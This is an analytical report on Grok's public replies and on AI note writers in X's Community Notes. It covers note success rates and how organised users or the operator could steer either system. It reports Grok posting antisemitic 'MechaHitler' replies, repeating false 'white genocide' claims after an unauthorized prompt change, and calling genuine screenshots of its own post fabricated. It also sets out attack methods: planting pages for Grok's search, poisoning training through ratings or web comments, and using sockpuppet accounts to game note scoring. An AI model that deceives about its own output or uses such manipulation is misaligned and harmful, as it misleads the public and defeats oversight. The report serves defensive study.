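De and colleagues found that only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. If the 1.8% counts every version separately, some of the failures are early drafts of successful notes, but the rate per post would still be only a little over 3%.

The main problem seems to be a shortage of ratings. A typical Collaborative Note had 5 raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for an AI-only note and 23 for a human-only note. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings before X will display it. Most Collaborative Notes therefore had no realistic chance of being displayed, however good they were.

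Revision makes the shortage of ratings worse. If 12 people rate the first draft and 40.9% of them return, the second version starts with about five ratings and needs five more. Other contributors may supply them, but waiting for them delays a correction that would probably have been late anyway.

The posts also differed, as no one had proposed another note on 76.5% of those with a Collaborative Note. These posts may have been harder to correct or less widely seen, so the low success rate does not show that feedback made the notes worse. Feedback may even have helped X reach neglected posts, since 65.9% of the posts with a displayed Collaborative Note had no other helpful note.

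### Are AI-written notes better than human ones?

Studies have found very different success rates for ordinary AI note writers, which do not revise their drafts in response to suggestions. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) analysed 423,915 notes for the R Street Institute, a US think tank. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

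| Source | Notes and ratings counted | AI notes rated Helpful | Human notes rated Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purnell | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Purnell | Only notes with a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| De and colleagues | Notes from February to May 2026, without Collaborative Notes | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | One AI note writer and people, on the same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
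| Li and Bakker | Only ratings from people who rated every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The choice of posts explains much of the difference. People can write a note on any post, including posts that few people will see. AI note writers receive posts that users have already questioned, which probably attract more raters. When Li and Bakker restricted the comparison to those posts, the human success rate was about twice as high as in Purnell's data.

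The AI note writer was also at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both AI and human notes, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and regularisation lowers a note's score more when it has few ratings.

Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant advantage. So few ratings remained that hardly any notes of either kind passed the display threshold (2.4% and 1.9%), and that difference could have been due to chance.

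Purnell's much higher figures of 88.8% and 68.5% leave out every note that never got a verdict. This avoids blaming a writer when nobody rates a note, but it also excludes notes that only one political side supported. A writer can also raise the rate by deleting weak notes early. If 20 of a writer's notes would be rated Helpful and 10 Not Helpful, the rate would be 67%. Deleting eight of the weak notes before they get a verdict would raise it to 91%, although no note has improved.

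Averages also hide how well the best human writers do. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that the most prolific account, an AI, had written 1,143 notes, of which 174 (about 15%) were rated helpful. The rate was 24% for the human contributor who ranked second by number of helpful notes. This AI account also wrote the misdated draft about the Boston protest.

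Raters' reasons suggest where AI notes are stronger and weaker than human ones. In Li and Bakker's study, people praised the AI notes' sources more often and called the notes biased less often. When raters criticised an AI note, they said it wasn't needed in 36.6% of cases, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The figure for human notes was 25.7%. Critics called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. The AI had almost no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a subject that Grok has also struggled with in public threads.

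The AI notes' advantage also depended on the rater's politics. In one version of Li and Bakker's model, it was about 10 percentage points among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about one point among right-leaning raters. That gap limits how much the advantage helps under bridging.

### Did AI add notes or replace human ones?

In June 2026, X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, but used only 22% of contributors' ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. It uses several models to choose posts, write notes and reject weak drafts.

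Contributors influence the Community Writer mainly through their past ratings. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained further on what people previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues do not say whether this training simulates raters with different viewpoints, as Li and colleagues had proposed. Another model compares each draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed, and rejects drafts that repeat a recognisable mistake.

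The Community Writer also checks the ratings of its published notes every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it could remove an accurate note before its likely supporters have seen it.

If a note has not succeeded after one or three hours, the Community Writer can write another. During June it drafted new notes for 35,993 posts but submitted only 1,363 of them, because the replacement had to be meaningfully different. X eventually displayed 78 of these (5.7%), a lower rate than for first attempts. The comparison is not a fair test of revision, because second attempts covered only posts where the first note had not yet succeeded.

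The average number of notes that became Helpful each day rose by 86.0% between 1 September 2025, the day before X admitted the first AI note writer, and 20 September 2026. Miller and colleagues say that AI note writers contributed to this growth and that their work adds to human writing. The figure includes both human and AI notes, and there was no comparison group without AI note writers.

The growth in displayed notes may conceal a fall in human notes. For every 100 notes displayed at the start, there were 186 at the end. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, everyone else wrote about 89 of the 186, including some by other AI note writers. Most of the growth would then be real, but human writers would have had fewer notes displayed than before. This estimate is only approximate because it combines figures from different months.

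People kept writing notes after the AI note writers arrived. Purnell found that they proposed about 60,000 to 70,000 a month from September 2025 to February 2026. AI notes may still have taken some of the raters' attention away from theirs, or led people to skip posts that already had an AI note. Miller and colleagues report that 42% of posts with a displayed note had proposals only from AI, and interpret this as a sign that contributors saw no need for an alternative. But people might have written notes on some of those posts if AI hadn't done so first.

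### Who controls the notes when AI writes most of them?

AI's share of displayed notes grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review put it at 5% to 10% in the autumn of 2025, and Indicator at about 18% in early January 2026. A tracker called *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* recorded a peak of 58.8% on 5 May, counting Collaborative Notes as AI. By June, X's Community Writer alone accounted for more than half.

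Critics fear that people will stop contributing if AI writes most of the notes. Indicator also argues that operators' settings determine which topics and languages AI note writers cover, which undermines the programme's original promise to broaden the range of voices. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, replied that people clearly value AI-written notes, since more of them are appearing on X.

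Ratings support Coleman's claim, but they can't show whether contributors will stay. The community already seemed fragile. Indicator reported that only 29% of the people who began writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. AI cannot have caused that decline, because it happened before X admitted AI note writers. The community also relied on a small group of people, with the top 1% of authors writing almost a third of all helpful notes in 2024.

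By October, critics were more concerned about who runs the AI note writers. In May, Indicator had described a programme increasingly in the hands of "hobbyists and researchers". *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reported that X itself runs the six AI note writers that now dominate the programme. The headline of *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026) makes the same criticism: "X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd." DiResta has supported Community Notes since 2022 and was building an AI note writer for the US midterm elections.

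X argues that the Community Writer has no special access. Miller and colleagues say that it uses the public interface, has the same quotas as other AI note writers and has open code, and that contributors decide which notes appear. This is a good answer to the concern that X could force its own notes onto posts, but it does not address omissions, because contributors cannot rate a note that the Community Writer did not submit. People can still write that note themselves, which is one reason a decline in human writers would matter.

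Competition may also be less equal than the shared rules make it appear. X's own AI note writer uses a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data, but X prohibits developers from using its interface or content to train a foundation or frontier model. Outside developers may therefore be unable to copy one of the main advantages of X's writer.

In interviews for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, 29 professional fact-checkers described AI note writers and community checking as tools that could support their work but not replace it.

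### What could a public reply bot borrow?

A public reply bot could accept suggestions based on their evidence, as Collaborative Notes are meant to do. If someone disputed the date of the bridge, the bot could identify the disputed claim, open the source and record why it accepted or rejected the objection. Researchers could then compare the bot's stated reason with the evidence. The bot could still make mistakes because it would judge the evidence itself, and Grok has previously insisted that a source supported its answer when it did not.

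Separate raters would check that judgement. The bot could propose a revised answer, and people with different viewpoints could decide whether it should replace the first one. Collaborative Notes lets the same people suggest changes and rate drafts, but a public bot might do better to exclude anyone who took part in the dispute from rating the revision.

There are too few volunteer raters to cover every answer. Purnell's data contain about 35.5 million ratings over nearly seven months, or about 1.2 million a week. Collecting ten ratings for each of Grok's roughly 2.2 million weekly replies would require 22 million ratings a week, and covering only the estimated 300,000 weekly debates would still require three million. An operator could reserve the raters for disputed answers with large audiences and use automated checks for the rest.

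A version history would keep a wrong answer from appearing above its correction in the thread. The bot could show the current answer first, followed by the earlier versions, the objections and the reasons for each change. Ratings of an old version shouldn't automatically count as support for a new one, but discarding them each time would recreate the shortage of raters that holds back Collaborative Notes. De and colleagues suggest using ratings from people who rated both versions to estimate how the other raters would have responded.

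The history could also help a correction last if the bot checked it whenever someone asked the same question in another thread. Collaborative Notes provide no evidence on this, because each note is attached to a single post.

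## Can organised users steer the bot or the notes?

A group that wants Grok to repeat its claim can post in the thread, plant material for Grok to find, or try to influence xAI's training data. It can also enrol its members as Community Notes contributors and have them rate notes together. Some of these routes affect a single answer, and others could affect thousands. xAI can change Grok's answers in every thread at once, deliberately or by mistake.

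### Influence from inside a thread

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code that handles users' posts before Grok replies. The update accidentally brought back old instructions for interpreting those posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot. During that time Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

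xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see how the output changes. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company blamed three instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that these lines had made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread.

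An extremist post above a request could be enough to change Grok's answer, without any argument from the user, because Grok's instructions made that post a model for the reply. Elon Musk wrote that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to CBS News. In its explanation, xAI puts more of the blame on its own code, and neither account identifies an organised group.

Objections did not reliably stop the behaviour. CBS News reported that Grok acknowledged several times that it had apparently made an error about a seemingly fictional person called Steinberg. It then mentioned Steinberg again and made further antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. At the rate Mei and colleagues measured that autumn, Grok would have posted about 200,000 replies in 16 hours, though only some would have been extremist.

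Toxic replies seem to be rare at other times. Migliarini and colleagues ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on the Grok replies in their dataset. It flagged 366 of them (0.09%), 150 as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insulting and 36 as sexually explicit.

Three annotators read all the flagged replies and found two main patterns. In some threads, users had told Grok to play a character. In others, Grok had copied a user's aggressive or profane tone. One user asked Grok to translate a message about deadly floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swear words added, and it complied. Another swore at Grok, which swore back while explaining why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water. These users changed the language of Grok's replies but apparently didn't change the facts in them.

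The 0.09% figure is probably too low. Detoxify flagged no identity attacks at all, although the dataset covers July 2025, when Grok was posting antisemitic material. The researchers warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data, and they sampled July at about half the usual rate. Even so, 0.09% of 2.2 million weekly replies is about 2,000, most of them probably crude rather than dangerous.

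After the July incident, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. A hate speech filter would not stop a polite falsehood, which a group would more likely want in a factual dispute. It also would not reduce the influence of many matching objections.

### Material planted for the bot to find

Because Grok can search X and the web, a group can influence an answer without replying to it. Its material only needs to appear in the results for a question users are likely to ask. The false article about the Bondi rescuer came from a website registered the same day, although a user also gave Grok the article's contents directly. In the Boston case, the misleading draft note came from an AI note writer, and nobody seems to have planned the deception.

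These cases don't show how often planted material succeeds. A successful page could affect every thread where users ask the same question, while a reply usually affects only one. Planting pages should work best during breaking news, before reliable reports appear. An expert interviewed for Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) said that using live information from the internet makes chatbots riskier.

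A disputed thread can become a source for Grok's later answers. Suppose 20 accounts insist that a bridge opened in 1874, and Grok correctly keeps its answer of 1878. A week later, someone asks about the bridge in another thread, and Grok searches X. It may now find 20 posts that give 1874 and only one, its own, that gives 1878, so the group may still influence the new answer.

Something similar could happen in Collaborative Notes, where, as De and colleagues describe, the system reads the comments under a post before Grok drafts a note. This helps when a commenter has found the original photograph, but a group can also fill the comments with a false claim. The system checks sources and rejects drafts with low estimated accuracy, and human raters then decide whether a note is shown. Grok's replies in threads appear without that decision by raters.

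An operator could tell the bot to treat posts in a disputed thread as claims to check, and to count copies of one claim as a single source. The bot could also give less weight to websites registered in the past few days. But strict versions of these rules would exclude genuine eyewitnesses, who may be the only sources in the first hour after an attack.

### Can users change what a model learns?

In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within 24 hours, users had baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler. Microsoft took it down and apologised. Tay is a famous warning about letting a bot learn from the public. Users can also bait a model within a conversation without changing what it has learned, as happened in the July 2025 incident.

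In June 2025 Musk asked X users to help train Grok by replying to one of his posts with "divisive facts", meaning statements that were politically incorrect but true. An organised group could have supplied many of the replies. It is unclear whether xAI used them or how it would have checked them.

A less obvious way to steer a bot is to rate its answers. Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad, and developers can use these ratings in training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could exploit this. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but not write the answers. The attacker got the model to sometimes produce a false statement and rated it positively whenever it appeared.

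Researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 10% of which came from an attacker. Before this training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's method. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

Having many honest users did not weaken the effect much. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because the malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and so do little to counteract them.

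The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer, which is what Grok does in a thread. In most of these tests, the model gave the same answer as before the training. It stated the false claim in 16% of its answers when half of the 10,000 examples were malicious. A second training method also produced much smaller effects. However, the attack got the model to write insecure code in 60% of open-ended tests, so reinforcing something a model can already do may be easier than teaching it a new fact.

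Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined an earlier stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random page would end up in the training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

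0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would therefore succeed. Earlier work by Souly and others found that 250 documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of different sizes. Getting 250 documents through would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which the team considers feasible with automated posting. But Souly's experiment tested hidden behaviour, and 250 documents may not be enough to change what a model says about a well-documented event. The team also inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, so it did not measure how many moderators would have removed.

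To test whether such comments matter, the researchers trained models to favour one company over a rival. The preference appeared at every model size, but later training on helpful conversations weakened it, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Commercial models are far larger, and the experiment can't show whether the trend continues at their size.

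A developer can defend against both attacks by looking for many ratings or comments that promote the same claim, limiting each account's influence and testing the new model before release. The attacks also have no effect until the developer trains and releases another model, which is too late to win a dispute in progress. If they succeeded, though, the false claim could appear in any thread, and there would be no objection or planted page for users to trace it to.

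### How could a group block a Community Note?

Bridging stops a large one-sided group from getting its own note displayed, but the group can still block a note that others find helpful, and its members don't have to disguise their views to do so. In the simplified version of the scoring model, note B had an average rating of 0.8 from each side and a score of 0.6. Suppose each side has ten raters, and 11 more people on one side rate the note 0. That side's average falls to 8/21, or 0.38, and the note's score falls to 0.39, just below the display threshold.

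In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated this on a larger scale. They generated about 1.8 million ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, then ran X's open-source algorithm on them. Because they had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count how many helpful notes the algorithm withheld.

Some of the simulated raters deliberately rated down notes that deserved to appear. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm displayed no good notes. When the bad raters targeted only notes with one political leaning, about 20% of raters could block all the good notes on that side without affecting the other side's. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to their politics, as few as 5% could block at least 90% of the targeted notes.

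X's filter for unreliable raters drops people whose ratings match the algorithm's verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, the filter worked well while bad raters were fairly rare. When they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed the verdicts, so their ratings matched often enough to pass the filter.

About 1.3 million people have rated at least one note, so 5% would be 65,000 accounts and 20% would be 260,000. Few groups could recruit that many. But a group interested in a single note only needs to outnumber its other raters, and a typical human-written note has 23 raters. The simulation may also exaggerate the danger, because its bad raters could always tell which notes were good and it did not model every safeguard that X uses.

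Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that are displayed. In their simulation, coordinated raters reduced that share from about 20% to 1%. However, X would need an independent way to classify notes by leaning, because the attack also makes the algorithm's own estimates less accurate. A low share isn't proof of an attack, since the algorithm withheld 30% to 40% of good notes even when every rater was honest.

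### How much depends on the most active raters?

A small group could also gain influence by rating very many notes. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% of raters produced about 80% of the 184 million ratings up to December 2025. On notes about posts by identifiable Democrats and Republicans, the most active raters were also the most polarised.

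In a rerun of X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their Helpful status, and another 7,768 notes lost their Not Helpful status. Removing the top 10,000 raters, about 0.8% of the total, changed the status of many more notes.

This shows that the system depends on a few people, but not that they manipulate it. Without those ten volunteers, many useful notes might never have appeared. Removing the same number of ratings at random would probably also change the status of some notes, and comparing the two results would show how much depends on who the ten raters are. The researchers also had to unlock notes whose status was already final, so these raters could not change thousands of old notes by leaving today.

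### How could a group get a bad note displayed?

To get a bad note displayed, organised users need accounts that appear to belong to the side that opposes it. In the simplified model, Note A had unanimous support from one side, none from the other, and a score of 0.3. Even a thousand more supporters from the first side would not get it displayed, because that side's average is already 1. But suppose the second side has ten raters, and three new accounts that seem to belong to it rate the note 1. That side's average rises to 3/13, or 0.23, and the score rises to 0.42, which is enough for display.

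Selvam, Baxter and colleagues studied this weakness in the core model in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). Several of them work on Community Notes at xAI. The model infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a group that controls several accounts can give them rating histories that suggest different political views. When those accounts later support the same note, the model may treat this as agreement between people who usually disagree.

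The researchers tested the idea on copies of real data, not on live notes. They calculated that fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 31.6% of recent below-threshold notes past the threshold, but only 10.7% of those in the lower half of scores and 1% of those in the lowest quarter. No note that already scored low enough to be rated Not Helpful could pass this way. The attack therefore works best on borderline notes, some of which may deserve to appear.

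The team roughly estimates that manipulating one note would cost tens of dollars, nearly all of it for maintaining the accounts. That estimate covers only the core model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and checks how scores change without the most active 0.1% of raters. In addition, it requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side, which would raise the number of false opponents in the example from three to four.

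X added another defence because of this research. It sometimes asks contributors to rate a particular note, and it now recalculates the note's score from only those requested ratings. If the result differs too much from the full score, X doesn't display the note. An organised group can't choose which of its accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1% of contributors, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts to supply the same number of ratings.

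Organised users may also find it hard to keep a false note in place. Once X displays the note, more people see and rate it, and their ratings can lead to its removal. By then, though, readers may have seen the note, and Grok may have cited it in a thread.

### Could X give unreliable raters less influence?

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose changing the scoring equation itself. At present, the model gives every rater the same influence on a note's helpfulness score once it has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. Their version adds one number for each rater, *ρ*ᵤ:

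predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *ρ*ᵤ × *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The number measures how closely a person's ratings follow the estimated helpfulness of notes after the model removes the effect of politics. Someone who rates at random or only along party lines should get a low value and so have little influence. The average is 1, and giving everyone a value of 1 would restore the present model.

The team tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. It first replaced some contributors' ratings with random, partisan or always-positive ones. A randomly chosen honest rater had a higher *ρ*ᵤ than a randomly chosen corrupted one about 96% of the time. The new model also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, which could help notes appear sooner.

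Coordinated attacks were harder to resist. The researchers created 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters with real rating histories and had each group rate down good notes from the other side. The new model reduced the resulting squared change in the notes' scores by 8.2% to 38.8%, depending on group size. Squaring exaggerates the benefit, and the typical change in score fell by about 4% to 22%.

The method might do even less against the accounts that Selvam and colleagues describe, which build their histories by rating most notes much as an ordinary contributor with a particular viewpoint would. They would probably get a normal *ρ*ᵤ and keep it until they had joined several attacks. Goyal and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent behaviour, which would help X react sooner but would not stop the first attack. X's requested ratings seem a better defence here because they don't depend on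 recognising the false accounts.

### What does each attack require?

| Target | What a group needs | What it could change | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's reply in a thread | One or a few accounts | Usually one answer | Instructions on how to treat users' posts, and filters |
| Grok's search results | A post or page that Grok finds for a likely question | Answers in many threads, especially during breaking news | Checking where a claim came from |
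| The model's training | Hundreds of ratings in tests on small models, or a very large number of web comments | Possibly every answer from a later model | Filtering the data and testing the model |
| A good Community Note | Enough raters from one side to lower its score | One note, or many from one side if the group is large | Rater filters and ratings that X requests |
| A bad Community Note | Accounts that pass as raters on both sides | One note at a time | Ratings that X requests, and detection of accounts that act together |

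A few vocal accounts may be enough to influence Grok, but they gain little in most threads because about 20 people see its reply. Displayed notes are harder to manipulate, but a manipulated note would be visible to everyone who sees the post. Grok sometimes uses notes as evidence, so a group that got a false note displayed might influence Grok's replies too.

Blocking a note may be the most efficient tactic for an organised political group, because it needs neither false identities nor technical knowledge. It is also hard to notice, because readers can object to a false answer from Grok but usually don't know a note exists if X never displays it.

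### What can the operator change?

The operator can steer the bot directly through its instructions, without having to argue with it or outvote anyone. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and also engaged in Holocaust denial, according to Michigan Public. The claims about South Africa appeared in answers to questions on a variety of topics. They came from an instruction that applied to every thread, so a user who objected in one thread could not have prevented them from appearing in the next.

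xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt. An employee had bypassed the company's review process for code, according to DeepLearning.AI's *xai blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. By the next day Grok seemed to be working normally and refused to discuss the subject. xAI announced new measures to improve transparency and reliability, and it published the prompt.

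The company did not disclose who had made the change or exactly what it was. According to Grok, the prompt had instructed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. This fits the replies, but DeepLearning.AI points out that a language model is not a reliable source on such questions.

In both May and July, the main cause was a change inside xAI, though users' posts also shaped what Grok wrote in July. The best-documented cases of somebody steering Grok across many threads therefore involve the operator's systems, not an organised public. An operator can also correct answers across many threads. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* reported that, after the July posts, xAI removed from Grok's published prompt an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

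X has similar power over Community Notes, since it writes the scoring code and can suspend contributors. But outsiders can use the published code and ratings to look for unexplained changes, which they can't do with Grok's replies. Attackers can also use the open data to work out how the system assesses their accounts. Selvam and colleagues still favour openness, which made both their study and the new defence possible.

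### Does publicity expose manipulation?

A defender of public bots could reply that these incidents show public correction working. Everyone could see Grok's extremist answers, users complained, and xAI intervened within about a day. With a private chatbot, each user would have seen only their own strange answer and might have taken it for a random mistake.

xAI made much the same point. In its first statement on 8 July, it credited X's millions of users with helping it to identify problems quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. Its later apology again thanked users whose feedback had helped to identify the abuse, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). A company that sells access to its users has reason to praise them, but the speed of both responses supports the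 claim.

Publicity works best against manipulation that anyone can recognise. A bot that calls itself MechaHitler or answers unrelated questions with claims about South Africa is obviously malfunctioning. An instruction that made Grok slightly favour one political party would be much harder to notice, because each reply could look reasonable.

Suppose Grok unfairly favours one side in 10% of its answers on a subject, and a hidden change raises this to 12%. Researchers would have to score about 3,800 answers from before the change and 3,800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to know when to look. The manipulations the public has caught are therefore probably the crudest ones, and nobody can tell from them how many others there have been.

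Public evidence can also disappear. In early July 2025, Grok wrote in the first person, as if it were Musk, about Musk's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok posted a follow-up apology, but the original post went viral and vanished almost a day later. Grok's replies to users then described genuine screenshots of the post as fabricated, according to Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*. The reporter had a screen recording of the original.

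Grok may simply have searched for the post, failed to find it and concluded that it had never existed. Users who asked the bot to settle the matter would still have received a false answer about what it had posted. An independent archive of Grok's replies would let them check for themselves.
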